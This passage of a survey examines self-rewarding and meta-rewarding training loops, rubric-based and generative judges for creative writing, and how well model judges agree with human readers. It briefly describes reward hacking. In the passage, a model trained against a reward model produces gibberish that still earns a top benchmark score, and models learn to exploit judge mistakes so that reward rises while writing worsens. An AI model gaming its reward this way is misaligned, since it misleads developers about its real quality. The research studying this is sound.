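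Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve even on the 805 prompts, and the last three rows of the table show falling scores. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps the model use what it already knows, and they suspect that their starting prompts contained too little reasoning. Another possible cause is that the judge often can't recognise a correct solution. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

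The loop made the model a slightly better judge, although it added no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading improved because it is a form of instruction following. But training on human-ranked examples had already raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three points. The wording of the grading instructions made a larger difference. Before the model trained on grading examples, agreement was 65.1% with one version of the five-point scale and 26.6% with another.

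### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends this loop by training the model's grading directly. The same model writes answers, judges them, and acts as a "meta-judge" that decides which of two assessments of the same answer is more accurate. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a public model with eight billion weights. It wrote seven answers to each prompt and assessed each answer eleven times.

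For each prompt, the researchers trained the judge on assessments of the answer whose eleven marks varied most. The meta-judge compared these assessments in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders because models often favor the text that comes first. The researchers then converted the results into scores with a Bradley-Terry-type formula and used the best and worst assessments as a pair for DPO.

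They also changed how the loop picks pairs of answers, to stop the answers from growing. If S<sub>max</sub> and S<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest marks for a prompt, the rule treats all answers with marks between

(1 − ρ)S<sub>max</sub> + ρS<sub>min</sub> and S<sub>max</sub>

as about equally good and selects the shortest. It does the reverse at the bottom, selecting the longest answer in the corresponding low range as the rejected one. If the marks run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the preferred answer is the shortest one with at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest with at most 4.2.

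Over four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. About 2.5 points of the gain came from fine-tuning on grading examples before the loop began. A version with length control but no judge training reached 35.5%, so training the judge seems to have added about four points. But the difference was less than one point at the end of the third round. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, which are within each other's margins of error.

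It is also unclear how much the judge improved. One test measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the model's choice of best and worst answers. After four rounds, agreement was 64.5% with judge training and 64.4% without it. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain faded in later rounds. The researchers suspect it faded because the judge trained on the model's own answers, which had become too different from answers written by people.

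Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the study lists no control with a frozen judge. Such a control would help separate the effect of a better judge from the effect of training the writer more. Even in the version without judge training, the judge's weights change every round because the judge and the writer share the same weights.

### Why the gains level off

These loops depend on differences between answers, which shrink as the worst answers improve along with the best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Yuan and colleagues' method for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini, an outside model, score the chosen and rejected answers. The average gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, a better answer that would have won 75% of comparisons before the gap shrank would win only 53% afterward.

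The mathematics of DPO makes the problem worse. Apart from the constant β, the change to the weights for each pair is proportional to

(1 − σ(r̂)) × (∇ log π(y<sub>w</sub>|x) − ∇ log π(y<sub>l</sub>|x)),

where r̂ is the expression inside σ in the DPO formula and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer y more probable. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, the two directions almost cancel and the model learns very little from the pair. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this and describe the result as a collapse of training. Their own experiment was less dramatic, since the ordinary loop's win rate kept rising, from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%.

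A coarse grading scale can hide whatever differences remain between answers. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, many answers tied on the five-point scale, and marks moved closer to five as training went on. This was partly because the judges became more lenient. When the researchers had successive judges grade answers from the original model, the average mark rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. The meta-judge contributed to this by training the judge to give higher marks. It preferred the assessment with the higher mark 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second.

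This is an example of a problem described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). When a system revises its own criteria, its score may rise because what the score measures has changed.

A self-judging model may also reward habits it already has. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified loop in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the model gives it. With β set to 1 and perfect training, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2% after one round, and 94%, 6% and almost nothing after two. This is a form of the sharpening described earlier, and it helps only if the most probable answer is also the best. Judging against a written scale is less circular, but the judge and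 the writer still share weights and probably many blind spots.

Length is the most visible of these shared preferences. If the judge gives slightly higher marks to longer answers, the chosen answers are longer on average, the successor writes longer ones, and the next round repeats the process. Length control reduces the effect but doesn't make the judge less biased. When the Meta-Rewarding researchers turned it off for the fourth round of the version without judge training, the win rate rose from 35.4% to 36.1%, but the length-adjusted win rate fell from 35.5% to 34.7%.

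### Attempts to keep the loop going

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to take rejected answers from the past, which they call anchored rejection. In each round, the current model and the original model both answer every prompt, and the current model grades all the answers. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer of all, which will often come from the original model, becomes the rejected one. They then train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and use its answer as the chosen one wherever it is better. Each round takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, so they compared two rounds of their method with four of the ordinary loop. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method had a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary loop.

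They also ran anchored rejection for four rounds without the future model, which is a better test of whether the loop stays useful for longer. The length-adjusted win rates after each round were 14.4%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 25.7%, compared with 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% for the ordinary loop. Anchoring led to a better model, but its gains still shrank each round, from 6.6 points to about 1. One possible reason is that a pair with a weak old answer teaches the model to differ from its past self, which it has largely learned to do after a few rounds, and teaches it less about which of two good answers is better.

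The full method's benefit may also depend on model size. With a 70-billion-weight model, the full method scored 38.7% on the length-adjusted measure, compared with 35.6% for the ordinary loop, and led by less than one point on the unadjusted measure.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judge that doesn't change between rounds. The six-billion-weight version gave about the same results as self-judging, and the 13-billion-weight version gave clearly better ones. This suggests that over a few rounds, a judge's strength matters more than whether it learns along with the writer. But in the Meta-Rewarding study, an outside reward model with 34 billion weights produced a lower length-adjusted win rate after one round than self-judging did, perhaps because the reward model favored long answers.

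*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* also compares current answers with earlier ones, and it alternates between training the policy and training the model that writes the grading criteria. Alternating gave an average of 69.5 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.4 to 68.7 when the two were trained one after the other. The gain is small and does not show how long alternating remains useful.

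Sui and Hooi try to train better judgment by measuring whether criticism helps. Several copies of one model, with instructions to play different characters, each answer a question. They rank one another's answers in pairs, write critiques, revise their own answers and rank again. The researchers convert both sets of rankings into Bradley-Terry scores. The reward for critic i is

Σ<sub>k</sub> max(0, V<sub>k</sub><sup>final</sup> − V<sub>k</sub><sup>init</sup>),

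where the sum covers every copy k whose answer it criticised. If one answer's score rises from 0.62 to 0.92 after revision, each of its critics earns 0.30. The copies also earn rewards for writing answers that the group ranks highly and for agreeing with the majority in the final ranking.

This is less direct than letting a model grade itself, but the group still consists of copies of one model. If all the copies score confident prose as if it were good reasoning, a critique that makes an answer sound more confident is rewarded. The scores are also relative, so if every answer improves equally, the rankings stay the same and no critic is rewarded.

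Sui and Hooi report stable training and scores 2.7 to 8.3 points higher than self-rewarding methods on five reasoning benchmarks, close to the scores from reinforcement learning with the true answers. That comparison is possible because the benchmarks have known answers. The results do not show that the method improves creative writing or ethical discussion, the kinds of task Sui and Hooi designed it for.

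Chen, Wang and Qu consider it an open question whether training an evaluator on its own judgments escapes this circularity or only moves it elsewhere. *RecurSE* (2026) accounts for this limit in its design. A judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item in a list of criteria, and a copy of the judge, updated after every training step, scores the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4. That score is the only reward. During training, the developers separately check the judge against human-verified examples to decide when to stop.

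## Rubrics, trained judges and other rewards for writing

A judge's choice between two pieces of writing doesn't show whether plot, style or length decided it, so a model needs thousands of such choices to learn what the judge prefers. Researchers have tried to build more informative rewards. Some break quality into criteria and score each one, while others train a judge to write out its reasoning before it scores. Another option is to use no judge and measure how predictable a real author's text becomes to the model. All of these methods still depend on people to supply criteria, rankings or novels.

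### Scoring a draft against a rubric

A rubric usually gives each criterion a weight. If criterion k has weight w<sub>k</sub>, and the judge gives draft y a mark c<sub>k</sub>(x, y) between 0 and 1 on it, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> c<sub>k</sub>(x, y) / Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>.

Suppose a prompt asks for a ghost story set in a lighthouse. The rubric gives a weight of 0.5 to following the prompt, 0.3 to a coherent plot and 0.2 to vivid detail. The judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the score is the sum of the weights for the criteria the draft meets. A draft that follows the prompt in vivid detail but has a muddled plot scores 0.7.

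Group-relative training then compares the drafts with one another. As in DAPO, each draft's weight in training, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The four scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so the advantages are about 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Training makes the first two drafts more likely and the last two less likely, giving the most weight to the best and worst.

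Each draft is compared only with others for the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if the judge marks some prompts more strictly than others. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the marks could take any value and the drafts scored 0.84, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.76, the advantages would be the same as before, even though the gaps are ten times smaller and might just be noise in the judge's marks. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing, so the largest advantage would be 0.04 here and 0.40 in the original example.

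Adding up the marks also hides which criterion a draft failed. A coherent, vivid story with no lighthouse in it scores 0.5, the same as a dull, muddled one that follows the prompt. Because both get the same reward, the model has to learn from many other drafts what was wrong with each.

A large training run needs thousands of rubrics, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a model to write them. The model receives a question and a reference answer, and returns a list of criteria, each with a title, a description and a weight. Its instructions divide the criteria into four categories: essential facts and safety checks, important reasoning, optional style or depth, and common mistakes. This works for questions in medicine or science, where a good reference answer exists. A request for a ghost story has no single reference answer, because many different stories could satisfy it.

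*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the rubric from the writing request alone. A model with 32 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, first proposes 15 to 20 dimensions of quality, at least half of them specific to the request. It then merges overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remain, and describes what a text at each level of quality would look like. Merging matters because a duplicated criterion counts twice. If the lighthouse rubric also listed "sensory language" with a weight of 0.2, vivid detail would in effect account for a third of the reward instead of a fifth.

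The reward in Writer-R1 is the total marks divided by the highest possible total. Each dimension has between five and eight levels, with two marks to a level, so a dimension with eight levels counts for about 1.6 times as much as one with five. The constructing model therefore sets the weights indirectly, through the number of levels it gives each dimension.

The writing model in this system also receives the rubric before it generates any text. When someone uses the finished model, a second small model, RubricGen-4B, predicts a rubric from the request and adds it to the prompt. The rubric therefore serves as both instructions and reward, which makes the results harder to interpret.

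### Comparing drafts on one criterion at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric with pairwise comparison. The judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained, so the method needs no human ratings or stronger model. People supply only the rubric, a fixed list of 13 criteria for short fiction. The model writes eight drafts for each prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs on a single criterion. A draft's score is the share of the other seven drafts it beats, so a draft that beats five scores 0.71.

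Training starts with one criterion, following the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps, ending with originality. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest. When all 13 are active, originality has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others about 0.04. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained models on single criteria, the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell, even though the models kept improving on the criterion they trained on.

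The argument for judging criteria separately is that an overall verdict reduces the influence of each one. Suppose the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and one draft is 2 units more original than another. If the judge compares only originality, it prefers the more original draft with probability σ(2), or 88%. If it compares the drafts on five equally weighted criteria averaged together, and they are equal on the other four, the difference shrinks to 0.4 and the probability falls to σ(0.4), or 60%. If the less original draft is slightly better on the other criteria, the preference may disappear or reverse.

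Motwani and colleagues show that when judgments are close to even, the information an overall verdict carries about a criterion is proportional to the square of that criterion's weight. An overall verdict on 13 equal criteria would then carry about 1/169 as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone. This assumes the judge can separate the criteria. A judge that marks every criterion by its overall impression of a story would return nearly the same verdict 13 times.

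Separate verdicts also take more compute. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, so with all 13 criteria active, each prompt needs 364 judgments even if the judge sees each pair only once. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drafts, and Motwani and colleagues suggest a tournament to rank larger groups with fewer judgments.

### Judges that reason before they score

A conventional reward model reads a text and outputs a number, while a generative judge writes an analysis before giving scores or a preference. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative judge built at Alibaba that reads a request and two drafts, writes down principles that suit the request, criticises both drafts and scores each from 0 to 10.

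To train this judge, the team began with about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing, and used a conventional reward model to select about 10,000 with a clear difference in quality. To produce examples of good critiques, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 of these pairs twice, once in each order. They kept the 500 pairs on which it agreed with the recorded preference both times.

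Jia and colleagues then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with the recorded preferences as the answer key. The judge earns a full point if it scores the preferred draft at least two points higher, and proportionally less for a smaller margin, so scores of 7.0 and 6.5 earn 0.25. It loses a point if it scores the other draft higher. They describe this as a way to give writing verifiable rewards, but the training only checks whether the judge agrees with past preferences.

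The judge compares drafts instead of scoring them one at a time, so the method has to turn comparisons into advantages. It picks one of the model's own drafts at random as a temporary reference. Every draft that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and every other draft gets −1. If the reference is the lighthouse draft that scored 0.7, only the best draft gets +1. If it is the draft that scored 0.2, the other three all get +1. The effect of the random choice averages out over many prompts. To limit that effect, the method drops a prompt if the results are too lopsided, which in a group of 16 means that 13 or more drafts get the same advantage.

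*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same random-reference method to train a model that continues a story from its background, character profiles and an outline. The paper reports that professional screenwriters ranked more than 4,000 pairs of continuations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote the reasoning behind each choice. It matched the screenwriters regardless of the order in which the continuations were shown on only about 1,400 pairs, and these became the judge's first training examples. For reinforcement learning, the team combined the remaining human rankings with pairs on which several commercial models agreed. An appendix describes the preference data as machine-annotated, so it isn't clear how much the judge's preferences come from screenwriters.

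The judge's reward in training also depends on its confidence. A confident wrong verdict gets 1.5 times the usual penalty, and a correct verdict with low confidence gets 1.5 times the usual reward. A confident correct verdict gets half the usual reward, so that training focuses less on cases the judge already handles well.

### How accurate the judge has to be

These judges are not very accurate. Jia and colleagues' judge agreed with the recorded preference on 57.5% of held-out pairs of creative writing and 54.8% of held-out pairs of everyday texts, such as messages and social media posts. Random guessing would score 50%. The storytelling judge reached 68.3% on 500 pairs that screenwriters had ranked, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

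Motwani and colleagues offer a formula that helps explain why a weak judge can still train a writer. Take two drafts from the same model. Let |Δ| be the difference in their true quality and q the probability that the judge prefers the better one. The expected gain from keeping the judge's choice is

gap = E[ |Δ| (q − ½) ] = μ × ν,

where E denotes the average over pairs of drafts, μ is the average difference in quality between drafts, and ν is the judge's average advantage over a coin toss, with pairs that differ more counting for more. If drafts differ by 0.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that is right 68% of the time gives a gap of 0.2 × 0.18, or 0.036. A judge that is right 57.5% of the time gives 0.015. The push is less than half as strong, but it still points in the right direction. In an idealised version of the training, the paper proves that a small update raises average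 quality in proportion to this gap.

Progress can therefore stop because the drafts have become equal in quality (μ near zero) or because the judge can no longer tell them apart (ν near zero). If the model learns to write texts that exploit the judge's mistakes, ν turns negative and the writing gets worse while the reward goes up.

As with the faulty checker for mathematics answers, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. When Jia and colleagues took eight votes from their judge on each pair, accuracy rose only from 57.5% to 59.2%. Eight independent votes, each 57.5% accurate, would have reached about 66%, so the judge seems to repeat many of its mistakes. Some of these mistakes may be on pairs that people would also disagree about.

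In the same study, the conventional reward model, which had learned from all 200,000 pairs, was more accurate than the generative judge, at 64.7%. But when the team used it to train a base model, some of the output became gibberish. The trained model still scored 8.87 out of 10, the highest score in the study, on WritingBench, a public benchmark on which a model grades the answers. Evidently, a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of texts is a poor guide to how it handles the strange texts that a model produces when trained against it.

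Li and colleagues instead found their generative judge more accurate than a conventional reward model of the same size, which reached only 54.1%. The difference may be due to the amount of data, since Li and colleagues had far fewer preference pairs. A conventional reward model has to learn what each score means from those pairs, whereas a generative judge can draw on what its base model learned about stories.

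### Rewards from an author's own words

Gurung and Lapata proposed a reward for story generation that does not use a model as a judge. A model reads a novel up to a certain point and writes a plan for the next chapter. The reward depends on whether the plan makes the chapter the author actually wrote more predictable.

In its simplest form, let L(c|s) be the average over the words of chapter c of −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives each word after reading the story so far, s. The reward for a plan z is then

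r(z) = L(c|s) − L(c|s, z).

If the typical probability of each word is 5% without the plan and 5.5% with it, the reward is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. A plan that steers the language model toward the wrong events lowers the probability, so its reward is negative. The method uses a collection of human-written novels but no rankings or rubrics, and the chapter works a little like the answer key in the mathematics loop.

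This reward is less reliable than an answer key in mathematics because a novel can continue in many good ways, while a mathematics problem has one right answer. A plan for a better chapter than the author's would probably score badly. A plan can also make the author's words more probable for reasons unrelated to quality, for example by naming the characters who are about to appear. If the language model learned the novel in pretraining, it can predict the chapter without a plan, so a plan can earn little reward. The reward also scores only the plan, not the prose that the model then writes.

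Motwani and colleagues tested a related bonus that uses no human text. To compute it, they show the model one of its drafts as an example and measure how much more predictable the other drafts for the same prompt become. They argue that a draft that helps predict the others has a clear structure and a consistent style. Such a draft might just as well be the most typical one, so they combined this bonus with another that rewards unusual drafts.

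The method did better without the bonuses on FictionBench, a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compares pairs of stories. It beat the starting model 73.9% of the time without bonuses, 60.0% with the bonus for unusual drafts, and 66.0% with both. On a different benchmark that checks whether a story includes required elements, both bonuses together raised the score slightly, from 80.9 to 82.3.

### What the writing experiments found

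The table compares each trained writer with the model it started from. Scores in different rows use different scales and can't be compared.

| System | Size of writer | Training material | Human graders | Model graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero, from Jia and colleagues | 32 billion weights | Unlabelled requests, mostly Chinese | None | 1.23 to 3.84 on the company's test set |
| Writing-R1, from the same study | A fine-tuned in-house model | The same kind of requests | Better on 47 of 166 requests, worse on 13 | 3.31 to 3.93 on the company's test set |
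| Writer-R1, from Zhao and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 19,000 synthetic requests with rubrics | 0.592 to 0.741, from four experts | 0.713 to 0.871 on WritingBench |
| Storytelling model, from Li and colleagues | 72 billion weights | About 5,000 excerpts from published novels | Won 72.4% and lost 17.5% over 300 prompts | – |
| Rubric Curriculum RL, from Motwani and colleagues | 4 billion weights | 200 synthetic story prompts | Preferred in 70.5% of comparisons | Preferred in 73.9% on FictionBench |

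Human graders preferred the trained model's writing in every study that used them, though Writing-Zero was graded only by models. These human preferences are better evidence than exists for most of the self-rewarding loops. However, the graders mostly compared a trained model with its own starting point, so the results show that the whole procedure helped but not which part of it did.

The storytelling study has the cleanest test of a generative judge. Li and colleagues trained two writers in the same way, one with the reasoning judge and one with the conventional reward model, and the first won 62.7% of comparisons between them. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the judge's first examples, winning 59.1% of comparisons and losing 25.4%. The team had already trained the writer on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, which gave it an advantage.

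Jia and colleagues' evidence on the same question is weaker. Readers compared Writing-R1 with a version trained with the conventional reward model. They preferred Writing-R1 on 28 requests and the other version on 18, and called 120 ties. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance almost one time in five. The two versions were also trained with different algorithms, so even a clear win would not have shown that the judge was the reason.

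In Writer-R1, the rubric seems to do more as an instruction than as a reward. For the smaller, four-billion-weight model, Zhao and colleagues report the following scores on WritingBench:

| Training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitating good answers, without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation, with rubrics that a model wrote in one step | 0.719 |
| Imitation, with Writer-R1's rubrics | 0.816 |
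| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

Imitation with Writer-R1's rubrics scored 0.091 higher than imitation without rubrics, and reinforcement learning added another 0.047. Rubrics written in one step gave no benefit during imitation, so the quality of the rubrics matters. These comparisons also include the effect of choosing better examples, because the team had Qwen3-32B write five answers to each request and kept the one that scored highest on the rubric.

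Another experiment suggests that a rubric can raise scores without any training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, scored 0.796 on WritingBench when it answered directly. When it revised its answers using RubricGen-4B's criteria as feedback, it scored 0.864, about the same as the trained four-billion-weight model. WritingBench grades each request on criteria written for that request, so a model given a good guess at those criteria has an advantage over models given only the request. The table of training methods doesn't include the untrained small model with the same rubric in its prompt, which would be the obvious control.

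The expert grades make it less likely that Writer-R1 merely learned to score well with one grading model. The four experts also scored the eight-billion-weight version higher (0.741) than LongWriter-Zero (0.684), a 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for quality, length and formatting. But the experts used the same criteria and scales as the model graders, so their scores show that they agreed the texts met the criteria, but not which text they would rather read.

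On HelloBench, another collection of long writing tasks, the gains were smaller. The eight-billion-weight model's score rose from 0.682 to 0.733, compared with 0.713 for LongWriter-Zero. Its answers were about a third shorter than LongWriter-Zero's. The smaller model improved overall but got worse at summarising.

For Rubric Curriculum RL, three people with professional writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Their preference for the trained model is convincing, but they did not compare it with simpler ways of training on the same criteria. GPT-5.2 did, on FictionBench:

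| Training | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all criteria from the start | 57.5 |
| Absolute scores, one new criterion at a time | 55.7 |
| Pairwise comparison, all criteria from the start | 69.6 |
| Pairwise comparison, one new criterion at a time | 73.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing drafts instead of scoring them. The curriculum adds about four points with pairwise comparison and nothing without it. The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter, since three random orders gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from changing the target, whatever the order. They also report that the method preserved most of the variety in the model's output and kept improving the model past 1,000 steps, while gains from training on a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred.

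The results were different on HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health. A curriculum with absolute scores improved the starting model by 13.4%, almost as much as the full method's 14.6%, while a fixed rubric with absolute scores improved it by 8.3%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects is close to checkable, so a judge can score it reliably without comparing two answers. It is much harder to judge whether a plot is compelling without such a comparison.

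Larger models gained more from the method. The trained model's win rate against its starting version rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion weights to 75.2% at 14 billion, which fits the idea that stronger models have more to learn from their own judgment. But training did not make up for size. The four-billion-weight model won 40.0% of comparisons with an untrained model twice as large, up from 12.1% before training.

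### Rubrics in larger training runs

Developers can combine rubrics and verifiers when training a general-purpose model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and found that the mixture did better than either alone. Rubrics can also help where an exact check exists. The survey describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise bad reasoning even when it leads to the right answer.

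Kimi K2, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, combined the two kinds of reward differently. During training, the model judged its own answers against rubrics, and the developers kept updating the judge on tasks with verifiable answers. Those answers gave the judge a source of correction outside its own judgments, which the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding loops lacked. As in those loops, the judge changed along with the writer.

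The scheme depends on judgment carrying over from one kind of task to another. A judge that gets better at spotting errors in mathematics may also get better at noticing that a story contradicts itself, since both require close reading. Why the judge would get better at noticing that a story is dull is less obvious. Song and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since the same model could check answers for only one of two tasks, trivia and sudoku.

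There is some evidence that Kimi K2 can at least write useful rubrics. Zhao and colleagues gave three DeepSeek models feedback based on different rubrics and had the models revise their texts. The revised texts scored 0.006 to 0.031 higher on WritingBench's scale when the feedback used Kimi K2's criteria than when it used criteria curated by people. For a fourth model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, the human criteria worked best. A grading model gave all of these scores.

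## Whether higher judge scores mean better writing

Most scores for trained models' writing come from other models, and a model can learn to score higher without readers liking its writing more. Researchers can test a judge by showing it pairs of texts that people have compared and counting how often it agrees with them. They can also ask readers directly to compare a trained model's writing with other writing.

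### How often judges agree with people

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the preferred one has at least 25% more votes even though it was posted later and so had less time to collect them. A judge that guessed would score 50%, give or take two points.

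The best of ten judges without special training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. Small reward models that the team trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%. But votes partly measure popularity. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, the winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. Vote totals also can't show how often two readers would agree about a pair, so it isn't clear how much better than 78% a judge could do.

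*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) used trained annotators instead of votes. Twenty models wrote responses in 51 categories, from poetry to product manuals, and the team removed any with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, includes a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least one point.

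On this test, 14 judges without special training averaged 53.9%. A few were clearly better than chance, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 65.7% in English and 62.7% in Chinese. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, which is too far below 50% to be explained by chance on 600 pairs. Training a writing model on such a judge's verdicts would push it away from what the annotators liked.

The table also includes the screenwriters' test that Li and colleagues used for their storytelling judge, and a test of newer judges from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

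| Test | Pairs | Judges | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 2,480 | Ten without special training | 58.1 to 73.1 |
| LitBench | 2,480 | Best trained reward models | 78 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 1,200 | Fourteen without special training | 46.4 to 68.7 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese | 600 | The same fourteen | 42.0 to 62.7 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, sample from 2026 | 263 | Eight, mostly newer | 51.1 to 63.9 |
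| Screenwriters' rankings | 500 | Li and colleagues' trained judge | 68.3 |

The large difference between LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench probably comes from the texts they use. LitBench uses amateur stories with very different vote totals, which vary a lot in quality, while WritingPreferenceBench uses polished model output without obvious mistakes. A model in training also produces polished drafts, so the lower WritingPreferenceBench figures probably better indicate how a judge performs inside a training loop.

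Ying and colleagues suggest that a reward model may need to reason before it decides in order to judge taste, because one model that does so scored 81.8% in English. However, two others that also reason first scored between 50% and 63%, and one of them is the same size as the model that scored 81.8%. In LitBench, training a reward model to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. The 52.7% average for conventional reward models in *Beyond Correctness* is also uncertain, because two unrelated models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

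In the 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, scored 63.9% when it reasoned first. With 263 pairs, each figure could be off by about six points. Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score by 4.6 points and left the other judges' scores the same or slightly lower. The ranking in this test did not follow general ability, though stronger models released since then may be better judges.

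People disagree about writing too. Motwani and colleagues had three annotators compare stories, and all three agreed on 70.8% of pairs. Assuming no ties, two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average, so even an ideal judge would often differ from an individual reader. Such disagreement can explain less of the judges' error on WritingPreferenceBench, which includes only pairs on which most annotators agreed.

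### What readers prefer

The results from Motwani and colleagues are the best evidence that training on a model's own judgments can produce writing that people like more. GPT-5.2 favored the trained model about as often as the readers did (73.9% compared with 70.5%), which seems odd because GPT-5.2 did little better than chance on WritingPreferenceBench. One explanation is that the trained model improved in ways that are easy to notice, such as writing stories with clear plots.

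Similar win rates also don't show that the judge and the readers picked the same stories. If their choices on each pair were unrelated, they would agree on only about 60% of pairs (0.705 × 0.739 + 0.295 × 0.261), even with win rates of 70.5% and 73.9%. The win rate is enough to decide whether the trained model is better on average, but training requires the judge to pick the better of two drafts of the same story, which is harder.

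A judge's verdict can also depend on how the researchers ask for it. On another writing benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 59.2% of comparisons. But when it scored the same models against a rubric, it gave the trained model a slightly lower average, 40.0 versus 40.8.

Fein and colleagues tested whether their reward model could choose among stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 readers from the US and UK compared the stories the reward model ranked best and worst for each prompt. Each pair was judged by 10 to 13 readers, who preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. That gap is small for the best and worst of 64 stories, and much smaller than one would expect from the reward model's 78% accuracy on Reddit stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet,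 the best judge without special training, did no better than chance on these stories.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with skilled writers instead of with earlier models. Writers with graduate training in creative writing and the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert and lay readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them.

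When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratio for choosing the AI text was 0.13 for quality and 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style, where 1 means no preference. Lay readers had mixed views. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI text, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style, and lay readers shifted in the same direction. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from the prompted models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. The researchers' analysis suggests that fine-tuning helped largely by removing habits such as clichés.

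The model improved by imitating books by published human authors, and no judge scored its drafts. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can reach the same level by grading itself, although it does show that the model could write much better prose than it normally did. The excerpts were also short, so the result is little evidence of whether a fine-tuned model could write a whole novel.

Several of the other gains also depended on human material. For example, Fein and colleagues' reward model relied on human votes, and Li and colleagues' writing model relied on novels and screenwriters' rankings. Motwani and colleagues came closest to a gain from generated signals alone, since people supplied only the 13 criteria. But they started with a small model that had plenty of room to improve, and their readers did not compare its stories with professional writers' stories.

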